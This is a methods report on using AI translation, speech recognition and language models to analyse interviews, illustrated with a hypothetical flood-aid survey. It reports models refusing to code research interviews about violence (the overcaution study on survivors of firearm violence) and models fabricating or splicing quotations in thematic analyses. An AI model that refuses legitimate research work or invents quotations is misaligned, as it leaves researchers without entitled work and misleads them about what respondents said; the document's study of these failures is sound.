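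**Person.** Sinhala speakers routinely leave out the subject when talking. English needs one, so the model may insert a person the speaker never mentioned, which Obeysekara and Jayatilleke call "syntactic forcing". If the woman's language works this way, her third sentence may begin "planted late", with no subject. Since the sentence before it is about the committee, a model could easily write "They planted late" and credit the committee with her family's work.

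**Gender.** Finnish has one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". *Translate With Care* (2025) tests translation from such languages into English, including sentences where a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun and sentences that give no information about gender, where any "he" or "she" is a guess. In the nearest available comparison, *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that every system it tested preferred masculine forms when translating gender-neutral Basque job titles into languages with grammatical gender. English nouns rarely show gender, but a similar preference in pronouns would overstate how many of the aid workers in a set of interviews were men.

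**Number.** The same words may be translated as "my child was ill" or "my children were ill", which give different counts of sick people in a household. Knowing the household's size from elsewhere in the interview won't settle which one the speaker meant.

When Gemini translated a Fulfulde statement that the White House task force "was established on 29 January", it wrote that the White House "will release" a report on that date. In an aid interview, the same shift from past to future would turn seed the committee had delivered into seed it had promised.

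### Negation

Negation errors occur in translation into English. Pakistan's statement that it would not evacuate citizens from China was translated from Lingala as a plan to launch a person into space with China. Meaning can also be reversed when the source contains no "not". "Turkey seized hundreds of ventilators destined for Spain" was translated from Kanuri as a report that Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain.

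For languages with plenty of training text, however, the danger seems small. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, some of them small, mainly on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and found that they preserved negation almost perfectly. Most of the test sentences were short, with one clause and an explicit word for "not", so the result is weaker evidence for rambling spoken answers.

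The team also looked for negation inside the models. They averaged the difference in internal activity between sentences with and without "not", then added or subtracted that pattern while the model translated a new sentence. This usually switched the translation between affirmative and negative while leaving its other content intact, and a pattern taken from English sentences also worked on other languages. A model can therefore get the negation wrong and the rest of the sentence right, so fluency and correct detail are no evidence that a "not" was kept. The experiment doesn't show that errors in ordinary translation arise this way.

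### Kinship and idiom

English sometimes lacks words for distinctions that another language makes. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) explains that Urdu has separate words for a father's mother (*dādī*) and a mother's mother (*nānī*), and for a brother's son (*bhatījā*) and a sister's son (*bhānjā*). An ordinary translation as "grandmother" or "nephew" drops the side of the family, which may matter in a study of who inherits land or who takes in relatives after a flood. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) cites a survey of kinship terms in 699 languages. The survey recorded 37,370 gaps, where a language has no word for a relationship that other languages name, and showed that such gaps can cause translation errors.

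The mismatch can also add information. The Indonesian word *kakak* means an older sibling of either sex. If the woman had said that her family stayed with her *kakak*, translating it as "my brother" would specify a sex she didn't mention and omit that the sibling was older.

AI can translate idioms and everyday medical terms word for word. In a Dinka conversation, "and with your history of diabetes" became "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" A reader might guess that "sugar" means diabetes, but the translation drops the patient's history and turns a statement into a question. A Fulfulde question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?", which is a request for permission rather than a question about a symptom. Another question, about sick people "at home", became one about sick people "in your town". The English reads well, but the error changes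 the unit of the survey from the household to the town.

### Three kinds of system on Nigerian speech

Those examples began as written text. With speech, the system also has to get the words from the audio. For *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais and colleagues recorded Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, along with Nigerian-accented English. Volunteers read out sentences from a set of 6,000, drawn mostly from news. The team then compared three kinds of system:

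- a cascade, with the Omnilingual recogniser followed by a translation model
- an end-to-end translation model, SeamlessM4T, with extra training on the new recordings
- audio language models, including Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Audio

The human evaluation used 100 recordings per language and the strongest system of each kind. If a system did not produce speech itself, a speech synthesiser read out its English. Three bilingual raters per language scored from 0 to 100 how well the English preserved the meaning.

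| System | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 (audio language model) | 99.2 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| Omnilingual ASR and NLLB (cascade) | 75.0 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| SeamlessM4T (end-to-end) | 4.1 | 29.0 | 59.3 |

The averages given earlier hide large differences between languages, although Gemini scored highest in all three. There are no human scores for Pidgin. Each language had its own raters, who differed a good deal in how strict they were, so this could explain part of the gap between Hausa and Igbo. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since Igbo also came last in the automatic scores. SeamlessM4T's 4.1 for Hausa reflects its lack of support for the language, and the team had to label the Hausa recordings as Arabic to use it.

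The kind of system also matters less than the table suggests. GPT-Audio is an audio language model like Gemini, but it scored worse than the cascade on an automatic metric in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá.

Gemini's translations were often longer than the reference translations. About half of those from Hausa were longer, by an average of three words. Maltais and colleagues read the 50 longest outputs and judged them all to be valid paraphrases that only made the meaning more explicit. An Igbo example in their paper is hard to reconcile with that judgement. The reference translation is "St. Andrews is famous for many things." Gemini wrote 31 words about the home of golf, the Old Course by the ocean and some of the most famous images in sport. The speaker mentioned none of these details, though they may all be true. They count as invention by Vasileva and Sim's standard, and a reader with only the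 English would have no reason to doubt them.

### Which words go wrong

Maltais and colleagues also examined which classes of word each design gets wrong, though only in translation out of English. Software labelled every word in the reference translation and in the system's output as a verb, number, name and so on. The team lined up the two sequences of labels and calculated, for each class, the share of reference labels that the output missed or replaced:

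$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{replaced} + \text{missing}}{\text{matched} + \text{replaced} + \text{missing}}$$

Gemini's errors were concentrated in content words, such as verbs and adverbs, and were rarest in conjunctions, names and numbers. It was also weak on symbols. The cascade did worst on symbols, numbers and punctuation, but fairly well on verbs. Maltais and colleagues suggest that audio models drift from the original meaning as they rephrase, whereas a cascade depends on the speech recogniser transcribing every number and symbol correctly.

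The measure is indirect because it compares labels such as "verb" rather than the words themselves. A translation with "sold" in place of "bought" counts as correct because both are verbs, and a good paraphrase that uses a noun instead counts as an error. The pattern may also change in the other direction, where the recogniser has to transcribe Igbo or Yorùbá instead of English. If the pattern did hold there, the flood team would have to check the number of sacks in a cascade's output and the verbs in an audio model's output, where "gave" might become "lent".

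Tone is a particular hazard for a cascade. In Yorùbá, *ti* can mean "from" or "of", while *tì*, with a low tone, means "to push" or "to lock". If the speech recogniser misses the tone, the translation model receives the wrong word.

### Why read speech flatters every system

The score of 99.2 for Hausa was measured on volunteers reading complete, edited sentences, so it may not hold for interviews. The volunteers were told to find a quiet room, speak clearly and avoid repeating words, and the team had noisy or faint test recordings redone. A respondent in a flooded village restarts sentences, leaves others unfinished, talks over the interviewer and refers to things only the two of them can see. The test's news sentences also resemble the text that models learn from, and some may have been in the training data, although Maltais and colleagues added new sentences to reduce that risk.

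Other tests give some idea of how much this matters. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) reports a Fongbe recogniser with a WER of 9.48% on carefully prepared recordings. Human raters gave its transcripts of YouTube audio an average of 36.5 out of 100, and Hausa transcripts 57.4. In *WaxalNet*, the best recogniser that covered all 19 African languages without extra training was a larger relative of the one in the Nigerian cascade. Its WER on spontaneous speech averaged 52.3%. Extra training on that kind of speech brought the rate down to 31.5%, which is still nearly one error for every three words.

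Audio language models face the same difficulty, though they may not lose as much as a cascade does. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on unscripted African speech from fields such as health, farming and government, and also reports a gap in noisy and specialised settings.

### Two languages of one region

Hausa and Fongbe are low-resource West African languages. Adjovi and colleagues had three commercial models translate written English into each, and three raters per language scored 50 sentences from 1 to 5.

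| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The Hausa translations were acceptable to good, but the Fongbe ones were close to useless. Gemini was the worst of the three tools for Hausa and the best for Fongbe, so a team that chose the tool with the best Hausa results would have picked one of the two that failed almost completely in Fongbe.

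The amount of data doesn't obviously explain the gap, since the collections Adjovi and colleagues drew on hold about 992,000 sentence pairs for Hausa and 915,000 for Fongbe. But the Fongbe collection is of poor quality, with corrupted characters and some Chinese in place of Fongbe. The models are also older than those in the Nigerian test, and the raters scored their own ability to read Fongbe at only 3 out of 5. The study tested translation out of English, so its scores don't apply to interviews translated into English, where models usually do better. The warning about treating neighbouring languages as alike still applies, because Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between Lingala and Dinka in translation into English.

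Results for a single language can also change from year to year. Google Translate's Somali-to-English output scored 57.5 out of 100 on an automatic metric in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. A team that had tested it in 2023 and used it in 2025 would have received far worse translations than it expected.

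## Invented quotations and biased coding in the analysis

Suppose the flood team has an accurate English text of all 200 interviews and uses a language model to reduce a hundred hours of talk to a few pages of findings. The model writes those pages one word at a time, as it does a translation, and it can put quotation marks around a sentence that no respondent spoke. It can also miscode passages, and do so more often for some kinds of household than for others.

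### Quotations that are not in the data

*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot on five health-related datasets. The original researchers had published both their data and a thematic analysis of it, which is a set of recurring themes with evidence for each. In September 2024 the team uploaded each dataset with one long prompt asking for four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each theme and supporting quotations, all within 800 words. Copilot answered in one to two minutes.

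The researchers then searched the data for every quotation, first whole and then in fragments as short as three words. They did the same for the quotations in the published human analyses.

| Result of the search | Human analyses | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word for word | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Some words changed, same message | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated in whole or part | 14.8% | 57.5% |

Each figure is the average of five percentages, one per dataset, and these varied widely. For Copilot's fabrications, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 44.5 percentage points. One sentence in the article mistakenly gives 44.5% as the fabrication rate. The published averages imply that Copilot produced 58 quotations and fabricated 33 of them. All 14 quotations from one dataset were correct, so 33 of the 44 from the other four were fabricated.

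One fabricated quotation began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland". It sounds more like a report than a person talking, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. The researchers thought Copilot might have merged several statements, but they couldn't identify which ones.

The human analysts probably made fewer errors than the figures suggest, because one of the original teams had deposited only 15 of its 54 transcripts and nobody could look up quotations from the other 39. But some of the human errors were real. In a study of Indian health workers, a published quotation about Covid precautions included "cleaning used masks", which is not in the transcript. Jowsey and colleagues also could not find some of that study's other quotations, and its authors did not reply to their email.

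In November 2025, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) published *Correction* to replace three incorrect supplementary files, including the table of quotations and the chart of their accuracy. They did not explain the mistakes or restate the percentages, so the figures above come from the original article.

### Smaller steps, and an unmarked cut

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blamed the design of the test, which required Copilot to take in a whole dataset and carry out every stage of the analysis at once. De Paoli redid the analysis for one of the five datasets, in which 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners talked about parenting. In the original test, Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotations from this dataset, altered the eighth, and produced no themes about the practitioners.

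This time OpenAI's GPT-4o received one interview at a time and returned a list of codes, each with a quotation. It produced 273 codes, which fell to 84 after duplicates were merged. Separate prompts then grouped codes into themes, which covered practitioners as well as parents. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations and reported finding all of them verbatim in the interviews, four with an "ellipsis".

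De Paoli's table gives an example of such an ellipsis. A practitioner said that there was "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever", began a remark about this being a basic, broke off, and ended with "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o gave this as "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", dropping fourteen words from the middle without marking the gap. De Paoli regards this as the kind of tightening researchers do when writing up results, and notes that the original authors also trimmed the passage.

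The cut does little harm there. But readers assume that the words between quotation marks were spoken together, and the same operation on the flood interview could produce this:

> The committee did not give us seed because my husband was working in the town then.

The spliced quotation uses only the woman's words, in the order she spoke them. But she gave her husband's absence as the reason the children helped with planting, and the spliced version implies that the committee turned away a household because it had a wage.

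By a strict standard, then, at most 17 of the 21 quotations were verbatim. If the sample is typical, about fifty of the 273 have unmarked cuts. It is also too small to rule out fabrication. With a true fabrication rate of 13%, a sample of 21 would still contain no fabrications about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.13)^{21} \approx 0.05$$

De Paoli also used a different model from Copilot's, more than a year later, so smaller steps may not explain all of the improvement. But the drop from seven in eight to none in 21 is large, and a team has little reason to repeat the single-prompt method.

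Newer models under strict instructions seem to invent few quotations. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a ChatGPT-based coding tool to code the transcript of a two-hour focus group in English, supporting each code with a verbatim quotation and a segment number. A researcher checked the quotations by hand and classed 1.2% as hallucinations, meaning that the evidence was absent or did not support the code. The total error rate was higher because it also included partial matches and passages from the wrong speaker. The study used only one transcript of about 12,000 words, which a doctor had prepared from the recording.

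### The wrong speaker, the first pages and the broad theme

In that test, the models sometimes coded the researchers' own speech despite instructions not to. If a model attributes an interviewer's leading question to the respondent, searching the whole transcript for the quotation won't reveal the error, because the words do appear there.

Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, explain that language models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input than to the middle. If the flood team's file opens with interviews from one village, the "main findings" could largely describe that village. A count of participants for each theme would reveal this, but Copilot never supplied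 the counts the prompt requested.

Software can also be designed to use only part of the evidence. Sadki (2026), in *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the reporting system of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which runs courses for health workers. For courses with more than 1,000 learners, an earlier version drew its qualitative claims from a sample of 40 people. It could then present the problems those 40 mentioned as statistics for the whole course, so the percentages could be misleading even if every quotation was genuine.

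A theme may also be accurate but too general to be useful. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and GPT-4o analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from fistula surgery. The women spoke Luganda, Runyankore and other local languages, and the team worked from English translations. GPT-4o's themes were generally accurate, and its analysis took about 2.5 hours of staff time instead of 15. But it produced only 39 codes, compared with the researchers' 54, and its summaries had less depth, less range and weaker excerpts.

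The model analysed each transcript separately and then condensed the 17 sets of codes into one, which lost some detail, including how often each code occurred. In the flood project, a theme such as "lack of institutional support" could cover three households that an aid agency would respond to differently: one that got no seed, one that got seed too late to plant and one whose school stayed shut.

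### Codes that miss some groups more than others

Readers can look up a suspicious quotation, but not a wrong percentage. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examines how coding errors affect such percentages, using 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. In them, Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. The interviews were in Bengali or Rohingya, and the team worked with machine translations into English.

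Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, one question and answer at a time. The codes included religious aspirations, secular aspirations (such as living with dignity) and low ambitions for schooling. Ashwin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes. Each prompt defined a code and gave four worked examples with reasons. For comparison, the team used a method called iQual, which trains small classifiers on the sociologists' coding.

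The team scored each method on 200 interviews that it had kept out of the training. For each code, recall is the share of the sociologists' labels that the model also applied, and precision is the share of the model's labels that the sociologists had applied. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On a scale where a perfect coder scores 1, iQual averaged 0.54, GPT-3.5 0.41 and the Llama models 0.29 and 0.27. All three language models overused most codes, and overused some much more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's.

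Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether facts about the interviewees, such as refugee status, sex, education, income and past trauma, predicted the errors. They predicted iQual's errors in one code out of 19, but the language models' errors in many. This bias changed the findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees voiced low ambitions for schooling more often than their hosts did, but that difference vanished in GPT-3.5's coding. GPT-3.5's coding also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence for this.

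A little algebra shows why such errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose a share $p$ of a group received no seed. The model finds a proportion $r$ of those cases and wrongly applies the code to a proportion $f$ of the other households. The share it reports is

$$q = rp + f(1 - p)$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for groups A and B, the reported gap between them is

$$q_A - q_B = (r - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

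As long as $r$ is larger than $f$, the gap shrinks but keeps its direction, even though the totals may be wrong.

Now suppose that 40% of both displaced and settled households received no seed, and that the model never applies the code wrongly. It finds 90% of the cases among settled households but only 60% among displaced ones, perhaps because displaced people use expressions it doesn't know. The report would then give 36% for settled households and 24% for displaced ones, and a reader would conclude that displaced families had fared better. Interviewing 20,000 households instead of 200 would only make the false difference look more certain. (A sample coded by people can correct such counts, as a later section explains.)

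The models in this test are several generations old, and some of their errors may have come from the machine translation. The journal version by Ashwin and colleagues, published online in 2025, also covers Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion.

### When the model refuses to read

The bias can be cruder than a missed expression. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to code hour-long interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington area who had survived firearm violence. They ran the models on university servers to protect the men's privacy, and an aid agency with sensitive interviews might well make the same choice.

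Across 118 runs with different prompts and ways of dividing up the text, the models refused an average of 44% of requests, usually because of descriptions of violence. The n-word almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the men were not using it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original study. They ignored up to 65% of what some of the men had described. Accounts from people with the worst experiences are likely to lose the most material, so the results would understate how bad things were. In the flood interviews, accounts from women who describe violence in a shelter could be lost in the same way.

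When the models did answer, they produced far too many codes, averaging about 3,000 per run compared with the human coders' 41 initial codes. About 10% of the models' codes matched a human code. Some of the rest might have been valid codes that the human coders had missed, so the team reread the source passages for a selection of them. The passages gave good support to the larger model's code "Racial profiling and police bias", but the smaller model's code about the Bloods gang was based on passages about injuries and fights. In its worst run, the smaller model mistook the men's dialect for subject matter and produced themes about their use of "get" and "like".

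These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may refuse less often. A team using any model can count the segments that come back without codes and compare the counts between groups of respondents.

### What high agreement can hide

Coding works better when the categories are concrete. In *AI in qualitative research*, written for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), Singh and Kumar had several language models sort more than 4,000 Swahili job descriptions from a Tanzanian phone survey into 21 occupations. The models matched the human coders in 80% to 87% of cases. The models worked directly from the Swahili, so no translation step could introduce errors. A smaller model trained on labelled Swahili examples did slightly better, at 89.3%, much as iQual beat the larger models in Bangladesh.

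Most of the errors were in short or ambiguous answers, long answers with distracting details, and jobs that fit two categories, such as "selling chickens", which could be farming or retail. Singh and Kumar suggest letting a model code everything and having researchers review the answers it marks as uncertain. That would catch many of the ambiguous answers, but not those the model misreads without marking them as uncertain. An overall accuracy of 87% also doesn't show whether the wrong 13% came mostly from women, or mostly from people in one region.

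Agreement is even less informative when a code is rare. In the focus group test, Hill and colleagues had a panel of researchers decide which of ten codes applied to each passage, and on average a code applied to 7.8% of passages. A coder who never applied a code would therefore have agreed with the panel 92.2% of the time. The language models agreed 93.5% of the time and two human analysts 92.7%, but the models found only 30% of the panel's labels and the human analysts 34%. The models did as well as the human analysts, but neither would give a trustworthy count of how often a code applied.

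Running a model twice doesn't show that its coding is right either. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to code 23 interviews about research data for three topics. Its two runs agreed perfectly on whether each topic came up, and the totals were close to those in the published human coding. But the model counted 30% to 70% more mentions than the human coders, even though the human counts covered more interviews. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the model overcounted or the humans missed some. For the flood team, a count of households that reported getting no seed would be safer than a count of mentions.

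### An objection to using AI at all

Some researchers would object to AI analysis even if it were more accurate. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers in 32 countries. They object to using AI in reflexive methods, in which researchers examine how their own background and assumptions shape what they see in the interviews. They argue that this work needs a person with a point of view to examine, and that a language model cannot take that person's place. The group also objects on grounds of social and environmental justice.

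De Paoli replies that the letter rests on philosophical assumptions about human thought rather than on evidence. De Paoli wants to follow the mathematician Alan Turing, who set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed testing how they behave. The test here would be whether a researcher and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human one. De Paoli adds that nobody can directly observe understanding in another person either, and that human analysts also publish quotations that nobody can trace.

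The reply counts against any claim that models can't find useful themes, because a test can disprove that claim. It doesn't answer the point about method. If a reflexive analysis consists of a researcher's own engagement with the interviews, a model's output isn't reflexive analysis, however good it is. The objection about justice would also remain even if the model made no errors.

The objection covers more or less of the flood project depending on how broadly one reads it. Interpreting the woman's sneer at the committee could be reflexive work, but counting the households that received seed is not. De Paoli reads the letter as broader than its title, citing its statement that qualitative research should remain "a distinctly human practice".

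### Tracing every quotation

Every quotation must be real, whoever does the analysis, and a team can check this with little effort if it prepares from the start. The prompt should require a word-for-word quotation for every claim, with the interview, segment and speaker it came from. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, first prompted Gemini and DeepSeek for "key quotes or phrases". The models returned some paraphrases, which were hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations. Keeping a record of each request also helps. Lu and colleagues' QualAnalyzer records the text, the prompt and the model's answer side by side in a spreadsheet.

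A script then looks for each quotation at the stated place, and only in the respondent's turns. The location matters because a phrase like "we planted late" may occur in fifty interviews. The script can ignore differences that don't affect meaning, such as line breaks or curly quotation marks, but not a missing word. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the script should check that the pieces on either side appear in order in the same answer.

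The Geneva Learning Foundation uses a script of this kind, called verify_quotes. On 28 July 2026 it blocked two finished reports after flagging seventeen quotations that did not appear to match the participants' original text character for character. Fourteen of them were verbatim. The script had flagged them because of attribution lines inside the quotation blocks, quotation marks that the data export had doubled, and formatting marks that one participant had typed. The AI model that drafted the reports had altered the other three by removing a stray space and smoothing a phrase.

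Only three of the seventeen warnings (18%) were therefore real, and the changes were trivial. But the diagnosis took an hour, and the same script would have stopped a report in which the model had dropped a "not". The foundation corrected the quotations and added tests to the script. Sadki acknowledges that the evidence for the wider system comes from one course and from the people who built it.

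A reviewer has to read every quotation that fails the exact match. The script can help by finding the most similar passage and highlighting the differences. The reviewer then restores the original wording, marks the cut or deletes the quotation. For the spliced sentence about the committee, marking the cut would not be enough, because the two halves don't belong together.

Even exact matches need to be read in context. If a respondent says "I would be lying if I said the committee gave us seed", quoting only the last five words reverses the meaning. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured a related problem in clinical text. Language models had to support their claims with verbatim quotations, and another model judged the quotations that passed the string match. Claude Sonnet 5's quotations supported 99% of its claims by a lenient standard, but only 38.5% by a strict one. The strict figure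 was 69% for claims of under 25 words and 25% for those of 35 words or more, probably because a longer claim has more details for the quotation to cover. Splitting each finding into short claims should therefore make it easier to support fully with quotations and easier for a person to check.

The last step is to look for passages that contradict the finding. *RAELM* (2026), a study of a method for designing software, is a good example. Its first author coded 14 interviews and used Claude Opus 5 to cross-check the coding. Each of the 1,976 extracts was labelled by stance, which made it possible to search for criticism. Of the 1,057 extracts that expressed an opinion, 45% endorsed the method, 41% criticised it and 14% were mixed. An analyst who wanted only praise could have chosen from about 475 genuine quotations, all of which would have passed a string match.

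The flood team can test the claim that the committee gave no seed in a similar way. It can search all 200 interviews for "seed" and "committee", including passages that the model left uncoded, and ask a fresh run of the model for evidence against the claim. It can also list which interviews the chosen quotations come from. If thirty quotations come from six households in the same village, the claim needs narrowing. Before the analysis starts, the Geneva Learning Foundation writes down what would count as evidence against each hypothesis.

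### A perfect match to the wrong words

A string match only checks a quotation against the source text. The health workers in the foundation's courses typed their own submissions, so a match confirms what they wrote. But a model may have produced an interview transcript, and a match won't detect its errors. If the recogniser dropped the woman's "not", an analysis model that copies accurately will quote "The committee did give us seed", and the quotation will match the English text exactly, with the right interview, speaker and segment. The same limit applies to *RAELM*, because its verbatim extracts come from transcripts that Google Meet produced automatically.

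In the flood project, the English text is also a translation, so matching a quotation to it can't even confirm that the English agrees with the transcript in the woman's own language. To check this, a speaker of that language has to trace the quotation back to the recording through links like those the Socioscope keeps.

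## Testing the tools on each language before fieldwork

Survey organisations can realistically listen to only 5–10% of their recorded interviews, according to *Automating Survey Quality Control Using AI*, slides from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (Sayouti, Wuyts and Glazerman, 2025). The supervisors who listen often don't know the language. If the flood team chooses a bad tool, nobody will notice most of its errors. To reduce that risk, the team runs a pilot before the main fieldwork. It records a few real interviews, has people transcribe and translate them, and runs two or three tools on the same audio.

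### Why published scores are not enough

*Omnilingual ASR* gives accuracy as a character error rate (CER), which is the word error rate (WER) calculated on letters instead of words. *Omnilingual ASR* reports a CER of 10% or less in 78% of 1,570 languages. But among the 546 languages with under ten hours of transcribed training speech, only 195 did that well. A CER of 10% is also less impressive than it sounds. If each letter independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word would contain an error 41% of the time:

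$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^5 \approx 0.41$$

Several wrong letters often fall in the same word, so the WER would usually be lower than that, though still well above 10%.

Scores also depend on the kind of speech. One version of the recogniser had an average CER of about 3% on a collection of mostly religious readings and about 20% on people answering questions in their own words. The two collections cover different languages, which may explain part of the gap. A gap also appears within a single language, Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, collected 612 hours of spontaneous speech from 512 people and trained a recogniser on 98 hours of it. Its WER was 29% on other recordings from the same collection and 36% on a small mixed set that included street interviews. CLEAR Global, a non-profit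 language organisation, considers a recogniser with a WER above 20% unlikely to be useful in practice and says 10% is commonly seen as desirable.

### Recording the pilot

Suppose the flood region has two main dialects, and the team wants to compare women with men and younger with older people, which makes eight groups. If the team interviews three people from each group and uses five minutes of each interview, it will have two hours of audio. The team should use the phones, interviewers and questions planned for the main study, and record in people's homes.

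The five minutes should be continuous, because cutting them into neat sentences would remove the silences in which recognisers invent text. The software around the recogniser also affects accuracy. On the German survey interviews, Schrottenbacher and colleagues got a WER of 8.0% with a voice activity detector, but 44.5% when they gave Whisper large-v3 the full recordings. So the pilot has to test the exact product and settings the team will use later.

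Some excerpts should include people switching between languages. The Bambara project kept French to a minimum during recording, and its transcribers replaced most of the remaining French words with a tag. This simplified the training data, but Diarra and colleagues acknowledge that it left their models unprepared for ordinary Malian speech. A pilot that excluded French in the same way wouldn't detect this problem.

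Public test sets rarely allow comparisons between groups of speakers. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, tested speech recognisers for CLEAR Global and the technology company Dimagi. Both of their Dholuo test sets contained only women, one Chichewa set contained only men, and one Hausa set had a single recording of a man. *AfriBED* (2026), a test set for Zambian languages, records speakers' gender and whether they are native speakers, but its speakers were recruited among computing students at the University of Zambia, who may speak quite differently from farmers in their sixties.

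### Making reference transcripts and translations

Making the reference transcripts takes the most work. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, timed ten Bambara speakers as they corrected machine-made drafts. Each hour of audio took about 36 hours of work at home, where power cuts are common, and about 30 hours in an office. Professional transcription of English typically takes three to six hours per hour of audio. Few people write Bambara often, because Malian schools teach in French, and most of the transcribers had studied the written language for less than three years. At the office rate, the flood team's two hours of audio would need 60 hours of work. The Bambara project later used an improved recogniser that produced better drafts, and correction then took only about 17 hours per hour of audio.

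Correcting a draft is faster than typing from scratch, but it favours the tool that made the draft when the tools are compared. The German references began as output from CrisperWhisper. In 418 places, or 0.73% of the words, the finished reference matched only CrisperWhisper, while most of the other recognisers agreed on a different transcription. Two of the five people correcting the drafts made noticeably fewer changes than the others. The flood team should therefore make its drafts with a tool that is not in the comparison, and have a second person check the references against the audio.

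Transcribers need written rules. Under the Bambara guidelines, they write what the person said, including repetitions and grammatical mistakes. They also spell out numbers and mark unclear speech. The flood team can adopt these rules, but should write out words from other languages in full.

Without such checks, a reference transcript can be less accurate than the tool it is used to test. *Omnilingual ASR* commissioned recordings in hundreds of languages, and some transcripts reached the project as handwritten notes that someone else typed up. About half of the critical transcript faults were mismatches between transcript and recording, and another 22% were incomplete or summarised transcripts. If a reference only summarises an answer, a recogniser that gets every word right will seem to have invented the words the summary leaves out.

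The team also needs to check that the text its reviewers rate is in the right language. DeRenzi and colleagues asked ten native speakers of Kanuri to rate sentences from several language models. Seven rated GPT-4o's sentences lowest, with averages of 1.4 or less out of 7, but three rated them highest. The lead reviewer explained that the sentences were good Hausa, not Kanuri, and should have scored low. If one of those three had been the flood team's only reviewer, the team could have chosen a tool that doesn't write Kanuri. The team should therefore first ask every reviewer which language the text is in.

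A bilingual person makes the reference translation from the corrected transcript and the audio together, and notes where English requires a choice, such as between "he" and "she". A second translator should independently translate part of the material. Where the two versions differ in meaning and both are defensible, scorers should accept either.

### When words have several spellings

Unsettled spelling can inflate WER considerably. In Dholuo, people write both *sa* and *saa* for "hour", and many Hausa writers use *za'a* where the grammatical form is *za a*. If the recogniser gets all forty words of the woman's answer right but gives five of them an accepted spelling that differs from the reference, her transcript has a WER of 12.5%.

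DeRenzi and colleagues had native speakers check 19 or 20 apparent errors in each language, chosen from words the recognisers often got wrong. All 19 in Dholuo and all 20 in Hausa were not errors, compared with only two of the 20 in Chichewa. The samples are small and far from random, so they can't be used to correct the published WERs. But they show that a team can't assume spelling explains a bad score, and that comparing WERs between languages is risky.

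The usual remedy is to normalise both texts before scoring. A script removes capitals and punctuation, writes all numbers the same way and replaces accepted spelling variants with a single form. A speaker of the language has to approve the list of variants, because a careless rule can hide real errors. Removing accents from Yorùbá, for instance, would merge *ti* and *tì*, which are different words. The speaker can then go through the fifty most frequent remaining mismatches and add any legitimate spellings that the list missed.

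### What to score

Besides WER, the team should count the most serious kinds of error separately. In the table, two hypothetical tools have transcribed the flood team's pilot of 12,000 words, half of them spoken by women.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| WER, everyone | 14% | 18% |
| WER, women | 19% | 18% |
| WER, men | 9% | 18% |
| Invented sentences | 9 | 1 |
| One-word answers missed, out of 120 | 30 | 12 |
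| Negations lost, out of 200 | 24 | 6 |
| Numbers wrong or missing, out of 150 | 27 | 9 |
| Names and key terms wrong, out of 100 | 20 | 8 |

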